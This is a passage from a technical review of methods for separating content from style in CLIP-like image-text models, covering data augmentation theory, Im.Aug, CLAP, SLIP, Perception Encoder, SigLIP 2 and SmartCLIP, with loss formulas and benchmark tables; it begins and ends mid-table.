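| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Direct: object rotation | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
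| Image rotation and colour distortion | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Direct: object rotation and hues | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

With direct changes, the class could always be predicted from the features, but with a single image augmentation it mostly could not, even though none of the augmentations changes the class. Class accuracy was 0.42 with colour distortion alone and 0.28 with large crops alone. It rose to between 0.97 and 1.00 only with crops and colour distortion together. The same combination works best on ImageNet.

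### Why single augmentations failed

Crops failed because they leave the ground's hue unchanged. Most other scenes have a different hue, so an encoder can match two crops of one scene by colour without learning any shapes. With small crops, the features predicted the ground hue perfectly and nothing else. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call such an easy cue a shortcut. In theory the encoder should also keep the class, since crops leave that unchanged too, but in practice it learned only the cue it needed to match the pairs.

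Colour distortion removes that shortcut but leaves others. Two recoloured copies still have the object in exactly the same place, and the features encoded its position fairly well. Distortion also creates images that no scene in the dataset could produce, because each part of a rendered scene has a single hue value, while distorted images vary in richer combinations of colour. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that this extra variation can give the encoder new regularities to encode instead of the class.

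Another problem is that pixel operations change several factors together. The theorem requires that when a style factor changes, it can take any value close to its old one, whatever the other factors do. But rotating a picture by 90 degrees moves an object around the centre and turns it by the same angle. The direction a horse faces, relative to the line from the picture's centre to the horse, therefore stays the same. An encoder can use this relation to match the two views, although the horse's position and rotation have both changed.

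The results of the direct changes did not fully match the theory either. When the team changed the object's rotation, regression still predicted the rotation with an *R*² of 0.28, presumably because the class influences rotation. When the team changed only the hues, so that rotation was the same within each pair, *R*² was hardly higher, at 0.30. The encoder seems to have kept the class and dropped the rotation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think some content is redundant when an encoder has only a limited number of other images to tell apart.

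They also conclude that crops and colour distortion together isolate the class as the only content, but their scores do not quite support this. With small crops and colour distortion, the features predicted the spotlight's position with an *R*² of 0.93, and the class carries no information about that position. The combination made the class easy to read from the features but did not remove all other information.

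The result also depended on the choice of augmentations and the settings of the loss. Adding image rotation to small crops and colour distortion made the ground hue reappear in the features. With Barlow Twins, a different loss for matching views, small crops and colour distortion gave a class accuracy of 0.81 and an *R*² of 0.85 for ground hue at the standard setting. Making one weight in the loss ten times larger changed these to 0.99 and 0.16.

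The results were similar on MPI3D-real, a dataset of over a million small photographs of objects that a robot arm moves. With crops and colour distortion together, the features still predicted the background colour, with an *R*² of 0.39 for large crops and 0.75 for small ones. They predicted the camera's height perfectly under every augmentation. Camera height counts as content because no crop or colour change moves the camera.

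The choice of augmentation therefore determines what counts as content, even when the result doesn't suit the task. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care in medical imaging, where a change that looks harmless may remove a sign of disease. They add that style can be worth keeping if its correlation with the label will last.

### Im.Aug: a small network on top of CLIP

Cai and colleagues applied this principle to a trained CLIP model in a method called Im.Aug. They left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trained a small disentangling network on the image encoder's output, aiming to keep content and drop style.

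Cai and colleagues trained on synthetic images. They wrote prompts of the form "a [art style] [image type] of a [object size] [object color] [class]", such as "a realistic sketch of a large black mug". Two art styles, eight image types, three sizes and ten colours give 480 prompts per class. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make one picture from each prompt, which came to 3,360 pictures for the seven classes in PACS and 165,600 for the 345 classes in DomainNet. The method requires the class names in advance but no real photographs. They trained a separate network for each dataset.

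Each training pair is a picture and an augmented copy. The copy has a 50% chance of being cropped, keeping at least 64% of the area, and a 50% chance of having its brightness and hue changed. If these chances are independent, a quarter of the copies are identical to the original, so the network learns nothing from them about ignoring style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that augmenting both pictures in a pair usually works better, because the two then differ in more ways.

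Write *f* for CLIP's frozen image encoder and *g* for the disentangling network. For a batch of *b* pictures **x**<sub>i</sub> and their copies **x̃**<sub>i</sub>, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(g(f(\mathbf{x}_i)),\,g(f(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{b}\exp\big(\cos(g(f(\mathbf{x}_i)),\,g(f(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

This is InfoNCE with altered copies in place of captions. The temperature τ is 0.5, fifty times CLIP's lowest value, so small differences in cosine similarity matter much less than in CLIP's training.

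The network has two linear layers and a shortcut that adds the input back to the result. For an image vector **z**, the output is

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{z} + \alpha\,W\,\mathrm{SiLU}\big(A(\mathbf{z})\big)$$

Here *A* is an ordinary linear layer, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. *W* is a linear layer whose weights all start at zero, so the second term is initially zero and the network returns CLIP's own vector. During training, the network learns a correction to features that already work instead of learning new ones from random weights.

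Training takes little compute because the network is small and the encoder is frozen. It took about 16 minutes for PACS and 3.3 hours for DomainNet on one graphics card. But the network receives only CLIP's vector, so it cannot restore details that the encoder has lost. For ViT-B/16, the network's output has 512 dimensions, the same number as CLIP's. In the simulations described earlier, encoders with more dimensions than the content needed used the surplus for style, and nothing in Im.Aug's design prevents this.

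### The weight α

During training α is 1. For classification, Cai and colleagues reduced it to about 0.2 for PACS and DomainNet, 0.14 for OfficeHome and 0.056 for VLCS, so the classifier applies only a fraction of the correction. If the network had learned to cancel a style component exactly, 80% of it would remain with α at 0.2, and more than 94% with α at 0.056. The classifier's features would therefore still mix content and style even if training had separated them perfectly.

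The best value of α may also differ between datasets. Someone with a new dataset would need a way to choose it, and if they used labelled images to do so, the method would no longer be strictly zero-shot.

For zero-shot classification, the same network processes the text vectors of the class prompts, although it was trained only on image vectors. Cai and colleagues argue that this is justified because images and texts come from the same hidden factors and CLIP's training has aligned their features. How well a correction learned from images works on text has to be tested, and Im.Aug raised zero-shot accuracy on some datasets but lowered it on others.

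### Why crops and colour changes cannot make a sketch

Cai and colleagues see Im.Aug's main weakness as its augmentations' inability to turn a photograph of a dog into a sketch of one. A brightness or hue change computes each pixel's new colour from its old colour, so a patchwork of light and dark hairs remains a patchwork in other colours. A crop only selects part of the picture and enlarges it. To make a sketch, a program would have to find the dog's outline, draw it as lines and leave out most of the fur.

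The medium is therefore the same in both members of every pair, as the camera's height was in the robot-arm photographs. By the theory's definition, the medium is content, so training does not push the network to discard it.

The loss even encourages the network to retain information about the medium, which can help distinguish pictures of the same class. Im.Aug's training set contains generated sketches and paintings as well as photographs, but the loss pairs each picture only with its own copy and treats all others in the batch as false matches, including those of the same class. PACS has seven classes, and its batches contain eight pictures, so if training draws them at random, each picture shares its batch with one other of its class on average. For the other datasets, the average is between one and two.

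If a batch contains a photograph and a sketch of a dog, and the network records only the class, both pictures and their copies have the same vector. Leaving out the other six pictures in the batch, the loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69. If the network also records the medium, the cosine between the photograph and the sketch might be 0.5 while each picture still matches its own copy perfectly. At a temperature of 0.5, the loss would then be ln(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>), or about 0.31. Recording the dog's pose, its breed and the background can lower the loss in the same way, as far as crops leave them intact. Recording the medium would no longer lower the loss if the photograph were paired with the sketch, but Im.Aug does not pair them.

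### Augmentation while CLIP trains: SLIP

Researchers can also augment images during the original training, when the whole encoder is being trained. An early example is *SLIP* (Mu, Kirillov and colleagues, 2021), which trained models to match augmented views of the same image, in addition to matching images with captions as CLIP does. It used YFCC15M, a set of 15 million images with English titles and descriptions.

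SLIP makes three versions of each image. The first is only mildly cropped, keeping at least half of the picture, and the model matches it with the caption as CLIP does. The other two are strongly augmented, and the model matches them with each other using SimCLR, a contrastive method. The same image encoder processes all three versions, and training minimises the sum of the two losses.

This raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 32.7% to 38.3% for a small vision transformer, from 37.6% to 42.8% for ViT-B/16, and from 40.4% to 46.2% for ViT-L/16. Training ViT-B/16 took 30.5 hours instead of 22.3 because the encoder processed more images.

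Mu and colleagues then tested whether the altered images alone explain the gain. They trained plain CLIP, without the second loss, on augmented images:

| Training of ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---:|
| CLIP with mild crops (baseline) | 37.6 |
| CLIP with colour changes and blur | 38.4 |
| CLIP with strong crops and flips | 36.0 |
| CLIP with all of these | 36.3 |
| SLIP | 42.8 |
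| SLIP, matching views of a separate set of images | 42.7 |

Augmentation alone added at most 0.8 points, and the full set of augmentations lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, so nearly all of SLIP's gain depends on the second loss. Even the 0.8 points may not come entirely from colour, because the model with colour changes and blur also used a simpler crop than the baseline. In the last row, the model matched views of 15 million other images, which shows that the augmented images do not need captions.

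The difference probably arises because the caption stays the same when augmentation changes the image. If a colour change turns a red car blue, the caption "a red car" becomes wrong, and the model learns that colour is an unreliable guide to captions. In the theory about captions, this mismatch is called perturbation bias. A strong crop can also remove the car. SLIP avoids both problems by computing the caption loss on a mildly cropped image with its original colours. It computes the view-matching loss on the output of a separate small network, which can discard colour while the encoder keeps it for the captions.

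The type of second task also mattered. Replacing SimCLR with MoCo v3 or BYOL, which also match augmented views, gave 41.8% and 41.3%. Replacing it with BEiT, which predicts hidden parts of an image, gave only 39.1%. This fits the idea that matching augmented views is useful in itself, although Mu and colleagues suggest that BEiT scored low because its training images, with parts hidden, look less like the test images.

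These results don't establish that SLIP improves effective robustness, because Mu and colleagues' main results cover ordinary ImageNet and 25 other classification tasks, but not the sketches, renditions or other shifted versions of ImageNet. The training set was also tiny by later standards, and Mu and colleagues observe that very large datasets reduce the need for augmentation.

### Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2

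Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), who developed a family of CLIP-like models at Meta, report in *Perception Encoder* that augmentation still helped at a much larger scale. They started from a standard ViT-L/14 and 2.3 billion image-caption pairs, then changed the training recipe one step at a time, keeping each earlier change. After each step they measured accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over six test sets: ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, taken from unusual angles.

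One step added strong random crops, changes in brightness and saturation, and horizontal flips. It did not yet add a loss for matching views, which SLIP uses, so it isolates the effect of altering the images. It raised the average across the six sets by 0.7 points and accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.4 points.

The average gain of 0.7 points over six test sets adds up to 4.2 points, and ObjectNet accounts for 2.4 of them. The other five sets, which include ordinary ImageNet as well as the sketches and renditions, therefore gained slightly under 0.4 points each on average, though one could have gained more and another lost. Still, most of the total gain came from photographs of objects in unusual arrangements, which crops and flips can partly imitate.

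Other steps raised the average by at least as much. Finishing training at a higher resolution added 1.4 points, and doubling both the batch size and the number of training samples added 1.1. Each step built on the ones before it, so augmentation might have had a larger or smaller effect if the steps had been added in a different order.

The gain seems to conflict with Mu and colleagues' finding that strong crops and flips lower accuracy. But the step in *Perception Encoder* also included colour changes, and the models processed 24 billion samples in training, about 64 times as many as in SLIP's standard training. With that many samples, it may matter less that crops cut the object out of some of them. Bolya and colleagues suggest that crops actually help, because any one object may be missing from the frame, so the model has to use the whole caption.

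SigLIP 2 is a natural comparison because it is a recent CLIP-like family of similar strength. Bolya and colleagues tested finished models from both families and from the original SigLIP. The table shows their zero-shot accuracy in percent.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SigLIP, B | 76.2 | 69.5 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 90.2 | 67.9 |
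| SigLIP 2, B | 78.2 | 71.4 | 73.6 | 55.0 | 91.7 | 68.9 |
| Perception Encoder, B | 78.4 | 71.7 | 71.9 | 62.4 | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP, L | 82.1 | 75.9 | 80.9 | 76.5 | 95.0 | 73.6 |
| SigLIP 2, L | 83.1 | 77.4 | 84.4 | 84.3 | 95.7 | 75.5 |
| Perception Encoder, L | 83.5 | 77.9 | 84.7 | 89.0 | 95.2 | 73.4 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 77.4 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 |

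SigLIP 2 improved on SigLIP on every benchmark, by far the most on ImageNet-A. At size B, it gained 9.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.0 on ordinary ImageNet and 1.0 on sketches. But SigLIP 2 changed several parts of SigLIP's training at once, so the effect of augmentation can't be separated from that of the other changes.

Whether SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder does better depends on the kind of shift. Perception Encoder did better on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A at every size, by 2.1 to 7.4 points. On sketches it did worse at every size, by 0.9 to 2.8 points, and on renditions it was level or worse. One would expect this pattern if strong crops and colour changes prepare a model for unusual photographs but not for another medium. However, the two families also trained on different collections of web images, and the one trained on more drawings would have an advantage on sketches whatever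 its augmentation.

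## Changing style by editing text prompts

Changing one word turns the prompt "a photo of a dog" into "a sketch of a dog", whereas cropping and recolouring a photograph of a dog cannot turn it into a sketch. Cai and colleagues therefore developed a second method, CLAP (Contrastive Learning with Augmented Prompts). It trains the same small disentangling network as Im.Aug, but on text vectors and without any images, and then applies it to image vectors as well.

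Im.Aug learns a correction from images and applies it to text, and CLAP does the reverse. Both are based on the assumption that images and captions share their hidden content and style.

### The prompts and their edits

The training texts are the 480 prompts per class from which Stable Diffusion generated Im.Aug's pictures, all built from one template. CLAP pairs each prompt with an edited copy, as Im.Aug pairs each picture with a cropped or recoloured one. Cai and colleagues defined five edits to the wording:

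| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| None | a realistic painting of a large red car |
| Delete the size | a realistic painting of a red car |
| Delete the colour | a realistic painting of a large car |
| Delete the image type | a realistic of a large red car |
| Delete the art style | a painting of a large red car |
| Swap the order | a large red car in a realistic painting |

A sixth edit adds noise. The text encoder reads a prompt as a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word, and this edit inserts four random vectors at the beginning, middle or end of the sequence. Cai and colleagues avoided inserting or replacing words at random because a new word might name a different object.

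Of these edits, the main experiments use only deleting the size, deleting the colour and swapping the order, each with a probability of 50%, plus adding noise for PACS and VLCS. The image type and art style always stay in the prompt. The VLCS settings file that Cai and colleagues published with their code sets the probability of deleting either to zero and switches off the option to replace a property with another word. So the main training runs never change "photo" to "sketch", which is the edit that motivates the method.

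### One training step

Take the prompt "a realistic painting of a large red car". One training step works as follows:

1. The program picks the edits at random. Suppose it deletes the colour and swaps the order, which gives "a large car in a realistic painting".
2. CLIP's frozen text encoder computes vectors for the original prompt, the edited prompt and the bare class name, "car".
3. The disentangling network adds its correction to each of the three vectors.
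4. The program does the same for every other prompt in the batch and computes the loss.
5. It adjusts the weights of the disentangling network to lower the loss and leaves the text encoder unchanged.

Write **t**<sub>i</sub> for the text encoder's vector for prompt *i*, **t̃**<sub>i</sub> for the edited prompt's vector, **n**<sub>i</sub> for the class name's vector, and *g* for the disentangling network. For a batch of *b* prompts, the loss is

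$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{e^{\cos(g(\mathbf{t}_i),\,g(\tilde{\mathbf{t}}_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(g(\mathbf{t}_i),\,g(\tilde{\mathbf{t}}_j))/\tau}} \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log\frac{e^{\cos(g(\mathbf{n}_i),\,g(\tilde{\mathbf{t}}_i))}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(g(\mathbf{n}_i),\,g(\tilde{\mathbf{t}}_j))}}$$

The left-hand term, called the edit term here, matches each prompt with its own edited copy. The right-hand term, the name term, matches each class name with the edited prompt, with the temperature fixed at 1. λ is the weight on the name term.

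In an invented example, the batch has eight prompts and τ is 0.5. After the network's correction, the car prompt has a cosine of 0.9 to its own edited copy and 0.5 to each of the other seven, so its edit term is about 1.42. If "car" has a cosine of 0.8 to the edited car prompt and 0.5 to the others, the name term is about 1.82. With λ at 1, the total for this prompt is 3.24.

The edit term compares a prompt that includes "red" with one that doesn't, so the network can lower this term by making the vector depend less on colour. Both prompts include "realistic painting", so the edit term doesn't directly train the network to remove the medium from the vector. The name term does, because it compares "car" with "a large car in a realistic painting".

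### Settings for each dataset

The settings for CLIP ViT-B/16 differ between datasets:

| | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classes | 7 | 5 | 65 | 345 |
| Batch size | 8 | 8 | 96 | 384 |
| Temperature τ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight λ of the name term | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Weight α of the correction in use | 0.208 | 0.056 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Training time, CLAP (minutes) | 11 | 11 | 14 | 47 |
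| Training time, Im.Aug (minutes) | 16 | 16 | 50 | about 200 |

Training runs for at most 8,000 steps. It stops early if the average loss fails to fall by at least 0.01 over five checks in a row.

The name term is the only one that compares prompts with and without a medium, but it has almost no effect for OfficeHome and DomainNet, where most of the shift between domains is a change of medium. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the name term for a batch of 384 is always below 8. Multiplied by 0.0001, it adds less than 0.001 to the loss, a tenth of the smallest improvement that counts as progress. Cai and colleagues explain the larger λ for PACS and VLCS by their small number of classes, which leaves few training prompts.

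### Does a network trained on text work on images?

CLAP's network receives only text vectors during training, but classification also passes image vectors through it. These are different kinds of input. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in two completely separate regions of their shared space, which is known as the modality gap. A common measure, used for example in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector:

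$$\Delta = \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{u}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{t}_i \right\|$$

Here **u**<sub>i</sub> and **t**<sub>i</sub> are the vectors of *n* images and their captions.

Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. According to *Mind the Gap*, the vectors from any one encoder lie in a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random starting weights have different cones before training begins. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a simulation in which a gap remained after training even with such differences between the encoders removed. The paper therefore attributes the gap to contrastive training itself.

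Plain CLIP can classify images despite the gap. If the gap adds the same vector **δ** to every image vector, the score of class *k* changes by **δ** · **t**<sub>k</sub> for every picture, apart from rescaling. This can favour some classes over others, but it doesn't remove the differences between pictures.

A network trained on only one side of the gap between text and image vectors has a harder task, partly because it is nonlinear. Suppose a SiLU unit in its middle layer receives values around 3 from text vectors and around −3 from image vectors (invented figures). Raising the input by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.11 near 3 but lowers it by about 0.01 near −3. A unit that cancels the word "red" in text vectors would then have almost no effect on red in image vectors.

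A change of style may also move text and image vectors in different directions, for example when "photo" is replaced with "sketch" in a prompt and a photograph is redrawn as a sketch. If the cosine between the two directions is ρ, removing the text direction from the image vectors leaves a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of the length of the image vector's shift. With ρ at 0.5, 87% of it would remain.

As with Im.Aug, Cai and colleagues assume that CLIP's training has aligned image and text features. Their experiments on VLCS provide some support. They varied α from about 0.03 to 32 and classified the images with bare class names. Accuracy stayed between about 82% and 83%, compared with 76.4% for plain CLIP. It was the same at 10 as at 32, which suggests that the correction already far outweighed CLIP's original vector at 10. A correction learned from text alone therefore preserves enough information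 to sort photographs into five classes.

Cai and colleagues also ran a test without text vectors, training linear classifiers on image features with one labelled image per class. CLAP's features gave higher average accuracy than plain CLIP's on all four datasets.

Both results show that the network can improve image classification, but neither shows that it removes style from the images. A linear probe for the medium, before and after the correction, would test this directly. The closest evidence Cai and colleagues give is a two-dimensional plot of image features, in which CLAP's classes form tighter and better separated clusters. The plot includes only art paintings from PACS, so it cannot show whether paintings and photographs of the same animal have moved closer together.

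The size of the gap is also a poor predictor of how well CLIP-like models perform. In *Mind the Gap*, increasing the gap sometimes improved CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which an extra loss term narrowed the gap and improved accuracy. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, the gap mostly shrank as either encoder grew, but zero-shot accuracy did not follow the same pattern.

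### Two prompts of the same class in one batch

Every batch size in the settings is larger than the number of classes, so any full batch contains at least two prompts from the same class. As with Im.Aug's images, the loss pushes these prompts apart, which trains the network to keep whatever distinguishes them.

Suppose two of eight prompts are about cars, one a painting and the other a sketch. Assume that the network has learned to drop size and colour, and that the other six prompts have vectors at right angles to those for cars. With τ at 0.5 and λ at 1, the loss for each car prompt is:

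| What the network does | Edit term | Name term | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drops the medium, so both prompts have the same vector as "car" | 1.03 | 1.44 | 2.47 |
| Keeps the medium, with the two prompts 40° to either side of "car" | 0.69 | 1.57 | 2.26 |

Keeping the medium gives the lower total, even with the name term at full weight. With λ at 0.0001, almost nothing would offset that advantage.

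This problem would disappear if each batch contained exactly one prompt per class, and comments in the published settings file suggest that this may be the case. According to one comment, the program checks the loss every 480 steps because there are 480 prompts per class. One pass through all the prompts would take 480 steps for every dataset if each batch held one prompt per class, but 300 steps for VLCS and about 431 for DomainNet if the batches were full and random. According to another comment, the batch size is deliberately larger than the number of classes, which would make sense if it were only an upper limit. This remains uncertain because neither the comments nor the paper's list of settings explains how the program fills a batch.

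If each batch does contain one prompt per class, the argument about style reverses. The edit term is then lowest when the vectors in a batch point as far apart as possible. For *n* classes, every two vectors then have a cosine of −1/(*n* − 1), and all *n* vectors add up to zero. PACS has seven classes, so once six of the vectors are fixed, the seventh has to be minus their sum. Those six stay the same whether the seventh prompt mentions a painting or a sketch, so the seventh vector can't depend on that word. At the lowest possible loss, the network would therefore keep only the class and drop every other word, including words that no edit touches.

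In that case the loss, not the edits, would isolate the content. The loss only pushes apart prompts with different class names, which amounts to training a classifier on the prompts, so the network would learn to ignore the medium. The same would be true of Im.Aug, which uses the same batch sizes. The paper's explanation, that editing a property teaches the network to ignore it, would account for little of what the network learns. However, a small network may not get close to the lowest possible loss in 8,000 steps, so the edits could still help.

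### Class names and the meaning of "zero-shot"

The training prompts name the classes of the test images, regardless of how the program fills its batches. CLAP is "zero-shot" only in the sense that training uses no labelled images. This use of the term is reasonable, since users of plain CLIP also have to supply the class names, but plain CLIP needs no further training when the names change. Cai and colleagues tested each network only on the classes it had trained on, so their results don't show whether it would help with a new class.

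The comparisons also give CLAP more information than the plain CLIP baseline, because CLAP learns from 480 descriptions of each class while the baseline uses one prompt per class. A closer comparison would average CLIP's text vectors over the same 480 descriptions, which requires the same names and template but no training. Radford and colleagues found that averaging over several templates can improve CLIP's accuracy by itself.

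The weight α is another choice that plain CLIP does not require. The published code includes a script that searches for the best value, and the chosen values vary by encoder and dataset. For PACS, α is 0.208 with ViT-B/16, 0.1 with ViT-L/14 and 0.03 with a large ResNet. In the experiment above, the exact value made little difference on VLCS, but Cai and colleagues did not report the same test for the other datasets.

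They did vary two other settings on VLCS, the temperature and the width of the network's middle layer. Accuracy with the bare class name ranged from 81.0% to 82.6%. For both, the value used in their main experiments scored highest. If they chose these settings by test score, that choice could account for up to about 1.5 points of the gain on VLCS.

### Which edits helped

Cai and colleagues also compared combinations of edits on VLCS. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four domains. The last column averages over four kinds of prompt: the two shown, "a [class] in a photo", and the class name with random noise in front of it.

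| Edits during training | Bare class name | "a photo of a [class]" | Average of four prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No training (plain CLIP) | 76.4 | 82.4 | 77.3 |
| All four deletions | 78.9 | 81.9 | 79.6 |
| All four deletions, order | 79.6 | 82.1 | 80.1 |
| All four deletions, noise | 82.0 | 82.9 | 82.0 |
| All four deletions, order, noise | 81.9 | 83.1 | 82.0 |
| Image type, art style, order, noise | 81.8 | 83.3 | 82.1 |
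| Size, colour, order, noise (main experiments) | 82.6 | 83.4 | 82.6 |

Noise made the largest difference. Training with only the four deletions raised accuracy with the bare class name by about three points but slightly lowered accuracy with "a photo of a [class]". Adding noise raised these scores by 3.1 and 1.0 points over deletions alone. One of the four test prompts in the last column is noisy, which favors training with noise, but noise helped with ordinary prompts too.

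It hardly mattered which properties the edits deleted. Deleting the size and colour gave an average of 82.6%, and deleting the image type and art style gave 82.1%. This would be expected if most of the benefit comes from pushing different classes apart, but VLCS is a poor test of that idea because it contains only photographs. A network that ignored the words "painting" and "sketch" would have little chance to show an advantage.

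The improvement on VLCS also depends on the test prompt and is much smaller with a good template. In the main experiments, CLAP gained 12.7 points with the noisy prompt, 6.2 with the bare class name and 1.0 with "a photo of a [class]".

### Simple templates and ChatGPT's descriptions

Cai and colleagues tested whether more varied training prompts work better, since they might cover more styles. They trained CLAP on prompts from four sources, using the same general-purpose edits for each, such as deleting or swapping random words. The table shows average accuracy on VLCS over the four kinds of test prompt, and the difference between the best and worst of the three prompts without noise.

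| Source of the training prompts | Average accuracy (%) | Difference between prompts (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training (plain CLIP) | 77.3 | 6.1 |
| Descriptions written by ChatGPT-3.5 | 78.2 | 3.2 |
| Style vectors from a method called PromptStyler | 81.2 | 2.7 |
| The template | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| "a [random word] style of [class]" | 81.6 | 0.7 |

ChatGPT's descriptions did worst. On the photographs from VOC2007, they even lowered accuracy with "a photo of a [class]" from 86.1% to 78.2%.

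The descriptions suggest a reason. Cai and colleagues asked for scenes with different backgrounds, conditions and image types. One description for "bird" has a pair of macaws in a rainforest, and one for "person" has a figure skater on an ice rink. Neither includes the class name. If a random edit deletes "macaws", little is left to identify a bird, so the edit has changed the content. The scenes also tie each class to particular settings, which the network could learn as cues. The template avoids both problems because it always includes the class name and uses the same colours, sizes and media for every class.

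ChatGPT supplied only 120 descriptions per class, compared with 480 template prompts, so the difference in accuracy may partly reflect the amount of training text.

The success of random words is harder to reconcile with the idea that edits must cover the styles in the test images. A phrase such as "a [random word] style of dog" doesn't have to describe a real style. But it keeps the class name fixed while the rest of the prompt varies, which may be enough for a network that only has to learn to ignore everything except the class name.

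### Rewriting captions: LaCLIP

CLAP leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged, while other methods change the text used to train them. *SmartCLIP* describes one such method, LaCLIP, which uses language models to rewrite the captions of training images.

Rewriting a caption has much the same effect as CLAP's order swap. The image stays the same while the phrasing varies, so phrasing becomes a less reliable guide to which caption belongs to which image. But a rewrite normally preserves the facts. If "a sketch of a cat" becomes "a cat drawn in pencil", the medium is still useful for matching, and the contrastive loss still rewards the encoders for keeping it. The rewrites would have to leave the medium out consistently to make the encoders ignore it, because even occasional mentions could be enough for them to keep it, as in the earlier example where captions named it in only one batch out of ten.

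Longer captions can also make a model worse at some tasks. *SmartCLIP* cites earlier work in which replacing the original captions with longer ones lowered text-to-image retrieval on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, from 84.2% to 74.1%.

### Selecting features for each caption: SmartCLIP

SmartCLIP keeps the information that captions mention and is designed to make it separable. It fine-tunes a pretrained CLIP model on about a million images with long, detailed captions, so it does not change the original training.

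SmartCLIP gives the example of a picture of a teddy bear on a chair, holding a pen. If three blocks of the image vector represent the bear, the chair and the pen, a caption that mentions only the bear and the pen should match the first and last blocks, whatever the middle one contains. SmartCLIP therefore multiplies the image vector by a mask, (1, 0, 1) in this case, before comparing it with the caption. A small network computes the mask from the caption, and a penalty encourages it to select as few dimensions as possible.

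When SmartCLIP compares an image with a wrong caption, it uses the mask for that caption, not the mask for the image's true caption. Otherwise, the mask alone would distinguish true pairs from false ones, leaving the encoders little to learn. Keeping the mask but using an ordinary contrastive loss sharply reduced performance.

*SmartCLIP* also proves that, under idealised conditions, the method recovers the concepts in each caption as a separate block, along with those that several captions share. If one caption mentions a bear and a pen, and another a bear and a chair, the method can isolate the bear even though no caption mentions it alone. The proof assumes that any selection of concepts can occur with any image, an assumption that fails when some images have only a few captions.

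In principle, this would solve the problem of style without discarding any style information. If separate dimensions encoded the medium, the mask could leave them out for "a dog" and include them for "a sketch of a dog". CLAP's network, by contrast, applies the same correction whatever the user is looking for.

The results for ViT-L/14 are mixed. The baseline is Long-CLIP, an earlier method for long captions that trains on the same images without masks. All figures are percentages.

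| Test | CLIP | Long-CLIP | SmartCLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding the caption for an image (COCO) | 56.1 | 62.8 | 66.0 |
| Classification: ImageNet | 75.3 | 72.9 | 72.5 |
| Classification: ImageNetV2 | 69.7 | 66.9 | 66.6 |
| Classification: scenes (SUN397) | 67.5 | 72.5 | 72.1 |
| Classification: road signs (GTSRB) | 50.2 | 48.9 | 52.4 |

The masks seem to help with retrieval. Ordinary further training on the same long captions lowered the COCO score to 37.9%, while SmartCLIP raised it by almost ten points. In classification, SmartCLIP stayed within half a point of Long-CLIP on three of the four tests, so most of the change from plain CLIP on those tests probably comes from the new training data. *SmartCLIP* attributes the lower ImageNet score to the dataset's short class names, which differ from the long captions in training.

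None of the nine classification tests in the paper uses sketches, paintings or other renditions of the classes. The closest to a distribution shift test is ImageNetV2, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points, similar to the 2.8-point drop on ImageNet.

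## Measured effects on zero-shot, few-shot and adversarial accuracy

CLAP raises the zero-shot accuracy of a standard CLIP model by about one percentage point with a good prompt and by up to six with a poor one. Im.Aug, which trains the same small network on altered images instead of edited prompts, lowers the model's average accuracy with every prompt. Cai and colleagues measured these effects using CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet.

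The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets.

| Prompt | CLIP | Im.Aug | CLAP | CLAP's gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "a photo of a [class]" | 79.7 | 77.4 | 80.6 | +0.9 |
| "a [class] in a photo" | 78.4 | 76.4 | 79.8 | +1.4 |
| Bare class name | 77.4 | 76.1 | 79.9 | +2.5 |
| Random noise, then the class name | 70.4 | 69.9 | 76.1 | +5.7 |

CLAP improves accuracy more with prompts on which plain CLIP does worse. With the bare class name, it raises accuracy from 77.4% to 79.9%. Much of that gain is available without extra training, since putting "a photo of a" before the name brings plain CLIP to 79.7%. With that prompt, CLAP improves on plain CLIP by 0.9 points.

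The average also hides large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | CLAP, bare name | CLAP, "a photo of a" | Im.Aug, bare name | Im.Aug, "a photo of a" |
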